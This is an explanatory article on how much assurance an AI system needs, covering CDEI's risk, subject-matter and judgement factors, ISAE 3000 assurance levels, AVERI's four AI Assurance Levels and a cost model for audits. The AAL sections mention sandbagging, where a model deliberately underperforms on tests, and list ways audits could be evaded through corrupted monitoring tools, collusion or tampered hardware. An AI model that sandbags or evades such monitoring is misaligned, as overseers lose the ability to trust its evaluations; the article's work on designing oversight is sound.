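# How much assurance an AI system needs: risk of the use, type of subject matter and who should judge

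## What AI assurance is and which three factors set its depth

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system meets stated criteria, and communicating the result so that others can decide whether to trust the system. The criteria can come from regulation, technical standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values, according to the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. The term began in accountancy, where an outside firm examines a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them, and later spread to cyber security and quality management.

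Much British thinking on AI assurance goes back to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that began working on it in 2020. The CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) compares an AI product to a supermarket ready meal. Shoppers cannot inspect the factory, so they rely on food safety and nutrition standards, and the supermarket relies on checks further up the supply chain, back to the farm. An employer who buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool needs similar assurance, and so do job applicants, but the CDEI found that the market for such checks on AI was fragmented.

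Assurance can be shallow or deep. A developer might fill in a questionnaire about its own system, or an outside team might spend a long time examining the training data and the model and talking to the staff who run it. Depth means how much the assessor examines, with what access, for how long and how independently. These determine how much confidence people can have in the conclusion. Deep assurance is too expensive to carry out on every system, so somebody has to decide how much each one needs.

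### The five elements, in one example

The CDEI borrowed its structure for assurance from the accounting profession and set it out in the extended version of *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). An assurance engagement (one complete assurance exercise) has five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

A tool that sifts job applications shows all five. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses one as a worked example in its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). In the example, a growing company has built and trained its own tool and brings in an outside auditor to look for unintended bias.

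The company is the responsible party, which is answerable for the system. The auditor is the assessor (accountants say "practitioner"), who gathers the evidence and reaches the conclusion. The assurance user is whoever relies on that conclusion. In DSIT's account, the auditor goes through the findings with the system's developers, so the company relies on an audit of its own system, and the applicants become assurance users only if somebody tells them the result. One report is unlikely to suit all users, because they want different things from an audit. The CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) distinguishes executives, who decide whether to adopt a system, from regulators, who check compliance, and from affected individuals, who need to understand enough about a decision to exercise their rights.

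The subject matter is the property under assessment. Under the CDEI's test, an assessor must be able to identify it, measure or evaluate it consistently, and collect evidence about it. An assessor can do this for "whether the software passes equally qualified applicants from different ethnic groups at different rates", but "whether the software is any good" is too vague, because two competent assessors could measure different things. A single system has many properties to assess, including accuracy, security and ease of explanation, and a good result on one is not evidence about the others.

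Criteria are the benchmarks for the judgement. DSIT divides the criteria for a bias audit into separate questions: what "bias" and "fairness" mean in this context, which metrics to use, what processes the company has in place, and how much bias, if any, is acceptable. DSIT says the answers should come from standards, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance." Its own examples are less strict. In one that it counts as assurance, a waste collection company assesses the impact of a new sorting system with a questionnaire adapted from a public toolkit.

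Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. DSIT's auditor asks for the company's data and for access to its systems, then measures what the sifting algorithm does. Another method, which the CDEI traces to research on discrimination, is to submit two CVs showing equal qualifications, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. Ten such pairs would be relevant but too few, and even ten thousand would be largely irrelevant if they were written for a different kind of job.

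The auditor then draws a conclusion. In the example, the auditor finds that applicants from one area get through the sift more often than others. This matters because home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. Until the auditor had tested that link, a careful conclusion would claim only a difference between areas.

### Trust, trustworthiness and who does the checking

A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The CDEI uses this distinction to define two errors. *Misplaced trust* is reliance on a system that does not deserve it, which leads to harm. For example, the employer installs the sifting tool, and qualified people from certain neighbourhoods stop getting interviews. *Unjustified mistrust* is refusal to use a system that does deserve trust, so its benefits are lost, as when the employer turns down a tool that would have sifted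 applicants more fairly than its own recruiters. Complaints or lawsuits tend to reveal misplaced trust eventually, but unjustified mistrust leaves almost no evidence because nobody sees the interviews that a better tool would have offered.

Assurance should produce *justified trust*, where people trust a system and are right to. The CDEI sees two obstacles to this. Organisations lack information because they need a reliable way to find out whether a system deserves trust, and communication is difficult because the evidence has to reach people in a form they can use. Since the trust must be justified, an honest assessment of a bad system should lower people's confidence in it.

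The existence of checks is also not enough to justify trust. The CDEI's cautionary cases come from industries with long experience of assurance. Volkswagen programmed its cars to display false emissions figures during tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave triple-A ratings to mortgage-backed securities while ignoring the risk that the loans would fail together. Both industries had criteria and assessors, and people relied on the results. An assessment that misses a problem can do more harm than no assessment, because people may then stop looking for the problem.

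The value of an assessment depends partly on who carries it out. Suppose the employer buys its sifting tool from a software vendor. Testing by the vendor is *first-party assurance*, testing by the employer before it relies on the tool is *second-party assurance*, and testing by an outside body is *third-party assurance*. These labels describe a relationship, so they can change depending on whose position is considered. The employer's test is second-party in relation to the vendor, but to an applicant it looks much like self-assessment, because the employer is answerable for the decision.

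Definitions of third-party assurance also differ on how separate the assessor must be. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines third-party assessors as individuals external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include the same company's audit department. The stricter definition, which requires a separate organisation, better fits the CDEI's concern that first- and second-party assurance would fall short in many cases because the companies involved have business interests in the result.

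### Three costs and three factors

The CDEI's advice on how to choose the right assurance takes up two sentences. They come near the end of the extended roadmap, in a passage on the challenges to trustworthy assurance, just before the list of the CDEI's own next steps. Choosing well, the CDEI wrote, means balancing the cost of mistrust, the cost of misplaced trust and the cost of the assurance itself: the two errors, in other words, plus the price of finding out. Striking that balance depends on contextual factors, of which the CDEI named three:

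- the risk level of the AI system in a specific use
- the type of subject matter to be assessed
- where expertise and responsibility for judgement should lie

Risk depends on how an AI system is used rather than on the technology itself. The CDEI says that a medical device with an AI component needs far stricter assurance than a chatbot that recommends content in a media app. The sifting tool, which decides who gets an interview, could also suggest training courses to existing staff. That use would carry less risk, because a mistake would waste only an employee's afternoon.

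Subject matter affects the kind of assurance needed as well as the amount. An assessor can easily repeat a test of accuracy against an agreed benchmark, but somebody has to judge what a system will do to society, because no benchmark can settle that. Assurance techniques therefore range from impact assessment to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement. Choosing the wrong kind can waste effort. The CDEI gives the example of a long, open-ended assessment of something that could have been settled by a simple test against an accepted standard.

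The factor of expertise and responsibility matters because the people with the expertise are often not the people responsible for the decision. The CDEI noted that a judgement may fall to someone, such as the assurance user, who lacks the ability to make it. For example, a personnel manager with no training in statistics may have to decide whether a gap in pass rates between two groups is acceptable. The vendor's data scientist understands the gap but will not have to answer for the hiring. The CDEI also observed that developers and executives would each like the other to be ultimately accountable.

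The three factors give good questions to ask about a particular system, but the CDEI gave no procedure for turning the answers into a decision. It did not rank or weight the factors, or explain what to do when they conflict, as they easily can. For example, a high-risk use calls for a firm conclusion, but no honest assessor can give one if the subject matter is long-term social impact. The list is also open-ended, since the CDEI introduced the factors with "such as". These gaps are understandable, because the CDEI wrote the roadmap as a plan for building a market and a profession, and it expected regulators and professional bodies to decide what level and type of assurance suited each sector.

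Eight months earlier, the CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) had come closer to a rule by splitting assurance into two families. *Compliance assurance* compares a system with an existing standard, and the CDEI called independent third parties essential for it. *Risk assurance* is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. It relies on the judgement of the person conducting it, often an executive of the organisation concerned, and the CDEI did not require independence. This split links subject matter to the choice of judge but leaves out how much is at stake. Applied literally, it would let a hospital alone judge an open-ended question about a system that could kill patients.

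### What happened to the factors after 2021

In the roadmap, the CDEI promised a more practical *AI assurance guide* for practitioners, which it published alongside the roadmap on 8 December 2021. The evidence suggests that the guide did not contain a procedure, although it was the natural place for one. The CDEI described the guide as a framework showing which techniques suit which aspects of a system, and *Fair by design* (2024), a paper on justifying claims that AI systems are fair, describes the guide's purpose in similar terms.

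The fullest account is TEA Platform's *Understanding the Assurance Ecosystem*, teaching material adapted from the guide. It covers justified trust, the people involved and their needs, and subject matter, which the guide places on four scales: observable to unobservable, objective to subjective, explicit to ambiguous, and certain to uncertain. These scales are an advance because they give an assessor something to check a property against. The account has no method for weighing subject matter against risk or for deciding who should judge. However, it includes only the parts of the guide that suit the platform's course, so the guide may contain such a method elsewhere.

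The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which DSIT described in November 2024 as part of the department. By then the unit had published the *Introduction to AI assurance*, the guidance with the recruitment example. It still covers two of the three factors, risk and subject matter, but discusses them separately. DSIT advises that low-risk uses can rely on a smaller range of techniques, while high-risk uses need a more robust combination. It also recommends qualitative assessment where uncertainty and subjectivity are high, and quantitative assessment where objective measurement is possible.

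DSIT no longer lists expertise and responsibility for judgement as a separate factor. Its closest advice concerns conformity assessment, the check that a product meets specified requirements before it goes on the market, which it says an independent third party should carry out, depending on the level of risk. Independence therefore depends on risk, whereas the CDEI treated the choice of judge as a separate question. This leaves one fewer question to answer, but the CDEI's factor also covered expertise, and an independent assessor may know nothing about recruitment.

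Later policy moved from how much assurance a system needs to who will supply it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market, but noted that the quality of what they sold was unclear and that technical standards were still developing. Its main remedy was to build a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that a consortium would draw up. The government launched that consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). A profession would give buyers some way to identify competent assessors, but they would still have to work out how much assessment to buy.

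## What deeper assurance adds

The depth of an audit has several dimensions, and an audit can be deep on one but shallow on another, so it isn't always clear which of two audits is deeper. For example, an employer who asks for a deep audit of its recruitment tool might get an auditor who has the full source code for three days, or one who visits for a year but sees only the reports that staff write.

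Accountants have the longest experience of this problem. Their standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets such standards worldwide. For AI, the most detailed scheme comes from AVERI, a nonprofit institute that OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, set up in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that AVERI launched with a research paper on auditing frontier AI. Frontier AI here means general-purpose models and systems no more than about a year behind the best in existence.

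### The dimensions of depth

Scope is how much the assessor looks at. At an AI company, the narrowest scope is a single model. A wider scope also covers the system around the model, such as its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can use. The widest scope covers the whole organisation, including its security, its unreleased models and how its managers decide what to release.

A finding about a narrow target can be correct and still mislead. AVERI calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways to make one. The auditor may examine the safest product while a riskier model runs inside the company. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so customers no longer use the version the auditor tested. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Or the company may defend its public product well but keep the model's weights (the numbers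 that make up a trained model) on a badly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without its safeguards.

An assessor with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and internal computations, and grey-box access lies somewhere in between. The version they get matters too, because they need one without safeguards to see how bad things could be if the safeguards failed. But access only gives an assessor the chance to find something, a distinction Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An auditor with full access could still base the report on two interviews.

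The length of an assessment limits what an assessor can notice. A prepared set of tests may take only days, but an assessor has to be present when a safety test threatens a launch date to see how the company behaves.

The IAASB treats the quantity and quality of evidence as partly interchangeable. Assessors are likely to need more evidence when the risk that a claim is wrong is higher, and they need less when the evidence is better. With some exceptions, the IAASB ranks evidence from outside the company above evidence from inside it, and what assessors observe above what staff tell them. A refusal to provide information can also count as evidence.

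Reliance on the company's own word is probably the hardest dimension for readers of a report to see. Under ISAE 3000, the assessor must ask the company to state in writing that it has handed over everything relevant it knows of. The IAASB regards such statements as necessary but never sufficient, and they cannot replace other evidence the assessor could reasonably expect to find. If the employer states that it never trained its sifting tool on applicants' addresses, the auditor still has to look at the training data.

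An assessment can also continue after the report, but under ISAE 3000 it ends there. The assessor must respond if a fact emerges later that would have changed the report, but has no duty to look for such facts. A conclusion about a process covers only the period examined. This suits annual figures better than an AI product, which the company may change within days. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

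AVERI proposes matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would look at governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each training run, release or incident as it came up, and monitor the product's behaviour automatically. A certificate would lapse or drop a grade after any material change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

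### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants condense much of this into two standard levels of assurance, which differ in how much *engagement risk* the assessor accepts. Engagement risk is the risk of reaching an inappropriate conclusion when the information being examined is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the assessor accepts more risk but still does enough to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because assessors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

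The IAASB breaks engagement risk into the risk that the company's information is wrong, the risk that its own controls fail to catch the error, and the risk that the assessor also misses it. Assessors directly influence only the last of these, so a deeper engagement adds a more thorough search for errors.

Suppose the employer states that men and women passed its sift at nearly equal rates last year, and that a manager reviewed every update to the tool. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the data team, compare quarterly pass rates and ask about any quarter that looked odd. If the explanation fitted what the auditor already knew, that could be enough. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might use monthly figures, check them against the underlying records and rerun a sample of old applications through the tool. An auditor who wanted to rely on the manager's reviews would also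 need evidence that they took place and worked.

Even under limited assurance, an auditor who suspects a material error must keep gathering evidence until it either removes the suspicion or confirms the error.

The wording of the conclusion also differs. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the employer's statement is fair in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor says only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement is unfair. The value of the limited conclusion depends on how hard the auditor looked, but a hurried reader could easily take the two conclusions as equivalent. The IAASB therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

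The summary matters even more because limited assurance covers a range, from barely meaningful to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB does not ordinarily expect anyone to quantify the level, so two reports with the same label can rest on very different amounts of work. The right level depends partly on the users, who need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them. In some cases, only reasonable assurance is enough. This corresponds to the CDEI's first factor, the risk of the use.

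Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are equally unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor cannot make up for a vague question by choosing the weaker conclusion. For example, an auditor who cannot say what would count as a fair sift cannot offer even limited assurance that the sift is fair.

Accountants can use ISAE 3000 for subjects as varied as a company's sustainability record and its compliance with a law. The standard does not mention AI, but they can also use it for a claim about an AI system if suitable criteria exist for judging the claim.

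### The four AI Assurance Levels

AVERI proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI companies, compared with the two strengths of conclusion that accountants use. The level indicates what readers still have to take on trust. Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, while those at the upper two are also meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

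| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Readiness forecast, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of the model, with some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access, with safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
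| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team examines one system. It runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes a limited attempt to get past the safeguards. It also reads documents the company provides and interviews key staff about the company's governance. Fortune likened this level to the outside evaluations AI labs already use. In AVERI's sample conclusion, three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

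That conclusion has the same negative form as limited assurance, and the same weakness. An AAL-1 audit can find abilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures of the safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. It will miss abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, and anything the company hides. AVERI accepts that some other professions would not call this an audit. An AAL-1 audit may not always qualify as limited assurance either, because the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, including its account of how it trained the model, and under ISAE 3000 a statement alone is never enough.

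At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and they check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They look for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. They also compare written policies with release checklists, records of decisions and what staff say happens in practice.

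At AAL-2, auditors would typically report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure for this launch. Such an audit should expose negligence, selective reporting of good results and basic security failures. The auditors assume that the areas they sample are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so they would probably miss a secret training run.

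By default, an AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does. Auditors stay for years, study the inner workings of the models and review decisions about training and release as the company makes them. They also use *compute accounting*, which tracks how the company uses its computing power, so that a large unreported training run would show up as unexplained use. They could then conclude that they had been able to monitor all major training runs and deployments continuously, and that the company had hidden no run above an agreed size.

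Most concealment would fail against an AAL-3 audit. Very sophisticated deception could still succeed, for example through corrupted monitoring tools, collusion between several parties or hardware tampered with before delivery. AVERI expects that a very sceptical party would still refuse to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is for that party. AVERI took the idea from arms control and suggests that AAL-4 could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Several teams with no shared dependencies would make unannounced inspections, keep logs that reveal any tampering and take sample chips apart to look for alterations. Whistleblowers could claim rewards for reporting hidden computing power. The auditors could then confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on training its models in dangerous skills, even allowing for attempts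 to cheat. They should catch quite small hidden training runs but could still miss a method of evasion nobody had thought of.

AVERI describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and the figure for the top levels is the least convincing. It covers AAL-3 and AAL-4 together, although AAL-4 adds separate teams, surprise inspections and the destruction of hardware. The AAL-1 and AAL-2 figures are for one engagement, while the combined figure for AAL-3 and AAL-4 is for a year, so a company that bought an AAL-2 audit for each of several releases could pay as much as it would for AAL-3.

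AVERI recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, it suggests that "most advanced" could mean companies that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Beyond that, it offers only general considerations for choosing a level. A lower level may be enough when an audit error would be less serious, and a higher one may be right when people are more worried about a risk or the company has strong reasons to cut corners. The CDEI had left the question similarly open in 2021. AVERI's recommendations also do not apply to companies that only deploy other people's models, which would include most employers with a sifting tool.

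### The forecasts for 2026

The AAL-1 forecast was likely to come true, because AVERI already counted one review among the first examples of AAL-1. In that review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the AI company Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

AAL-2 was supposed to be ready by the middle of 2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. Practice seems to have lagged behind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI in September 2026, says outside evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, which is much closer to AAL-1. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, published by the Federation of American Scientists the same month, says safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies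 themselves or by vendors they selected. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes in Britain and the United States had also tested models before release, though that testing did not amount to AAL-2 either.

AVERI forecast when AAL-2 would become feasible, and an audit can be feasible without anyone commissioning it, so the forecast may have been right about the methods. But it was too optimistic as a guide to what a buyer or regulator could expect to see by mid-2026.

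According to GovAI, the chief executives of frontier AI companies committed to embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents much as employees do. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in the autumn. AVERI had suggested embedded auditors as a simple route to the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need, so companies began to adopt a feature of the upper levels before AAL-2 was in general use.

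### Where a single ladder fails

Embedded assessments fit badly on a single scale of assurance levels. GovAI recommends that they start with at least three areas: how a company monitors the AI agents that work inside it, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended. Assessors would work continuously and report at least quarterly. Their access and duration would be close to AAL-3, but they might not examine whether the public product encourages self-harm, which AVERI includes among the risks an audit should cover. Rating such an assessment AAL-3 would overstate the assurance it provides, but a rating of AAL-1 would ignore most of what the assessors had learned. Conversely, a research group could test a public chatbot every day for years without seeing any internal documents.

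Under ISAE 3000, an assessor can give separate conclusions on different aspects of the same subject, each with its own level of assurance. For example, an auditor could give the employer reasonable assurance about pass rates and limited assurance about how it handles complaints from rejected applicants. A single overall grade would hide this difference, which an applicant with a complaint would want to know about.

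Another difficulty is that a higher AAL combines more confidence in each claim with a wider range of claims, and a buyer may need only one of these. In AVERI's sample conclusions, the AAL-1 example is about help with cyberattacks and the AAL-3 example is about hidden training runs, although a real AAL-3 audit would presumably cover cyberattacks too. Accountants keep confidence separate from range by having the auditor do more work on the same statement about pass rates.

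The ladder is easier to defend when the worry is deception. A company with something to hide will hide it wherever the auditors are not looking, so an audit is only about as strong as its shallowest dimension. White-box access to a model is little help if an employee has carried a copy out of the data centre on a USB stick. When the worry is honest mistakes, nobody is deliberately keeping problems out of the auditors' sight, so strong evidence of one kind can make up for less of another. A single ladder therefore makes most sense at AAL-3 and AAL-4, which AVERI itself called very difficult and infeasible respectively in January 2026. It makes least sense at the lower levels, which cover nearly all the assurance that people can buy.

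A deeper audit also adds confidence only about what it examines. AVERI argues that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model can be fully credible only if the model has been audited too, but it also wants separate checks on how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. If the sifting tool ran on a frontier model, the employer could learn a good deal about security and hidden training runs from an AAL-3 audit of the model's developer. The audit would not show whether the tool rejects more applicants from one neighbourhood than another. Finding that out requires testing the tool on job applications.

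## Weighing misplaced trust, lost benefits and the cost of checking

Testing the sifting tool on job applications would cost the employer money and might not be worth it. A short calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how to weigh the CDEI's three costs: misplaced trust, unjustified mistrust and the assurance itself.

It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the tool is unfit for use
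- *L*, the loss if the employer uses an unfit tool
- *B*, the benefit lost if the employer rejects a fit one
- *c*, the cost of the check
- *m*, the chance that the check misses an unfit tool
- *f*, the chance that the check fails a fit one

If the employer always obeys the result, its expected cost is:

*c* + *p*·*m*·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

An employer that checks the tool pays *c* whatever the result. The expected cost of misplaced trust is *p*·*m*·*L*, because the loss occurs only if the tool is unfit and the check misses the problem. The expected cost of unjustified mistrust is (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*, because the benefit is lost only if the tool is fit but the check fails it. An employer that uses the tool without checking it faces an expected cost of *p*·*L*.

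Suppose *p* is 10% and *B* is £2m. A light review costs £20,000 and misses half of all unfit tools. A deep audit costs £300,000, which is within AVERI's price range for AAL-1, and misses one in ten. Both wrongly fail 5% of fit tools.

| Loss from an unfit tool | No check | Light review | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | **£0.10m** | £0.16m | £0.40m |
| £5m | £0.50m | **£0.36m** | £0.44m |
| £10m | £1.00m | £0.61m | **£0.49m** |

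The light review is the cheapest option when *L* is between £2.2m and £7m, and the deep audit is cheapest above £7m. The rows differ only in how much damage the tool could do, so the choice of depth depends heavily on the risk of the use.

In the £5m row, the deep audit is better than no check, but an employer that compared only those two options would overspend. The light review removes half the expected loss, and the audit would cost £280,000 more but reduce the expected loss by only another £200,000.

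### When a check is worth nothing

Decision theorists have a general method for valuing a check. *The Last Expectation* (2026) defines the value of information as the expected reduction in the loss from a decision when the decision-maker learns more before making it. This value is the expected loss from the best decision available now, minus the average loss from the best decision after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If the best decision is the same after every result, the value is zero, however accurate the check. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) similarly treats information as valuable to the extent that a decision-maker could, in theory, use it to decide better.

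The £1m row is an example. Out of 1,000 such tools, 100 are unfit, and the light review fails 50 of those and 45 of the 900 fit ones. A tool that fails therefore has a 50 in 95 chance of being unfit, or 53%. If the employer uses it anyway, the expected loss is £0.53m. If the employer rejects it, the expected lost benefit is £0.95m. Using the tool is the better choice whether it passes or fails, so the employer has paid £20,000 for a review that should not change its decision.

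The deep audit does hardly any better. It catches 90% of unfit tools but is still worth nothing to this employer. A tool that fails it has a two-thirds chance of being unfit, so using the tool and rejecting it have the same expected cost, £0.67m.

A failed light review changes the decision only when *L* is above £1.8m. Between £1.8m and £2.2m, the review is worth something, but less than its fee.

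Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, applies this reasoning to trial runs of AI systems. He first estimates the value of perfect information, which is what a trial would be worth if it never gave a wrong answer. No real trial can be worth more than this, so the estimate can rule out some trials quickly. In the £1m row, a perfect check would save £100,000, so the employer can turn down a £300,000 audit without knowing how accurate it is. For the remaining trials, Srivastava estimates the value of the information each could provide. He does not recommend a trial that costs more than its information is worth unless there is another stated reason for it, such as a legal duty to check.

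The employer can always refuse to use the tool, which costs it an expected £1.8m in lost benefit. Once *L* passes £18m, refusing is better than using the tool unchecked, so no check is worth more than £1.8m to this employer, even if the potential loss runs to billions. Once *L* passes £141m, refusing is also cheaper than buying the deep audit and following its result, because the audit passes too many unfit tools.

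### What conformity assessment costs

The fee is the easiest of the six quantities to find out. While the EU was preparing its AI Act, the European Commission hired the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to produce estimates. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, from late 2020, estimated the fee for assessing a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop.

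An outside examination of that one system would cost €23,000, or 13.5% of the development cost. The developer would spend €4,800 of this on paperwork, and the assessor would charge €18,200 for about 50 hours of review, testing and audit. It isn't clear that anyone could buy such an examination, because experts told the study team that assessors of medical software did not offer them, due to the time, the cost and a lack of expertise.

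The alternative is to have an assessor audit the company's quality management system (its procedures for designing and checking products) and then review the documents for each product. The study estimated that a company of 100 people with no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050, including the cost for its first product. A company that only had to upgrade its system would pay €117,750 to €174,800. Either would then pay about €71,400 a year to stay compliant. Most of the initial cost is for the system, so the documents and review for another product would cost only €13,000 to €37,500. The right *c* for a large vendor's tenth product may therefore be less than a tenth of the right *c* for a start-up's first.

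Some of these figures now look low. Experts at the study's own workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI staff. The study also assumed €1,550 a day for auditing a quality system, but BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (October 2025) lists €2,390. BSI is a certification company that was still working towards approval as an assessor under the AI Act when it published these prices. Reviewing the technical documents costs €4,356 a day, with a three-day minimum. With the standard application fee, that comes to nearly €20,000 before the audit of the quality system begins, although smaller firms get 10% to 20% off.

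The study did not estimate the cost of delay, which can be high. Certification of IT security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, according to a survey the UK government cites. BSI charges €10,925 a day for a "dedicated" review with a more predictable timetable. This is two and a half times its standard rate, so it must expect some customers to pay that much for predictable dates. In its 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission warned that late standards and delays in appointing assessment bodies could raise compliance costs significantly.

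The much-quoted figure of 17% is the study's estimate of what a company would spend each year to meet the AI Act's requirements, as a share of the system's development cost. It excludes the cost of checking whether the company has met them. The Centre for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the figure to argue that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the requirements covered only high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total. The full 17% also applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

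Compliance costs are a smaller share of spending on bigger projects. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance for large general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in each model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time and was costing a draft of the law, but the gap between 1% and 13.5% is too wide for those two facts to explain fully. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who introduced AVERI's assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), expect automation to reduce some audit costs for frontier companies, but they expect that some costs will always remain.

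### The numbers nobody has

The values of *p* and *m* can't be looked up like prices, and changes in either can reverse the answer. If the light review misses 90% of unfit tools instead of half, following its verdict in the £5m row would cost £0.56m, which is worse than no check. If the review does miss only half but just 2% of such tools are unfit, no check would cost £0.10m and the review £0.17m.

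Buyers have little information for judging the quality of AI assurance. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Many of these tools are not audits, but an auditor who relied on a bad metric could unknowingly miss many problems.

*m* can be measured by planting faults and counting how many the assessor catches. Srivastava uses this approach for the controls on AI agents, such as human reviewers who look for bad refunds. He credits a control only with a cautious estimate of its catch rate, the lower 95% confidence bound. By that rule, a reviewer who caught 17 of 20 planted faults would get credit for about 66%, not 85%. For an assessor with the same record, *m* would be 0.34 instead of 0.15. The method only covers faults that somebody has thought of planting.

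In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal (2026) measured how audit success changed with the auditor's data, computing power and access to the model. Some access was important, but further access could bring diminishing returns. Data and computing power mattered more for traditional fairness audits, while access mattered more for detecting manipulation and lies. Auditors could partly make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. So the employer, which is worried about fairness, might reduce *m* more cheaply by giving the auditor more job applications than by negotiating with the vendor for the model's weights.

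The potential loss is no easier to estimate, partly because it grows with use. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, an AI system handles refunds, 1% of its actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. The company will accept an expected loss of $300,000 a year. During a trial with 300 cases a day, the expected loss is $219,000 even without reviewers, so the system passes. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, it would be $1.2m. The company's reviewers can check only 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions they see. The expected loss would still be about $828,000, so the company would have learned very little from a successful trial about whether it could afford to expand.

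Catastrophic losses cause a worse problem, because nobody has the data to estimate their probability well. If a disaster would cost £100 billion, an expert who puts its probability at 1 in 10,000 gets an expected loss of £10m, and another who says 1 in a million gets £100,000. This guess affects the total far more than the fee and the lost benefit, which people can estimate. An expected cost also treats a certain loss of £1m as equal to a 1% chance of losing £100m, although the £100m loss might bankrupt the company.

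One response is to set a ceiling on expected loss, as in the refund example, and apply it regardless of the benefits. Under Srivastava's rules, a system that exceeds the ceiling fails, however large its projected profit. The company still has to estimate the loss, though. For catastrophic risks, the formula is probably most useful for identifying which guess the decision depends on.

### When the vendor knows a check is coming

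The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but a vendor that expects a check may build a better tool. If the prospect of a light review halved *p* to 5%, the expected cost in the £5m row would fall from £0.36m to £0.24m. A policy of checking can therefore be worth more than the information from any single check.

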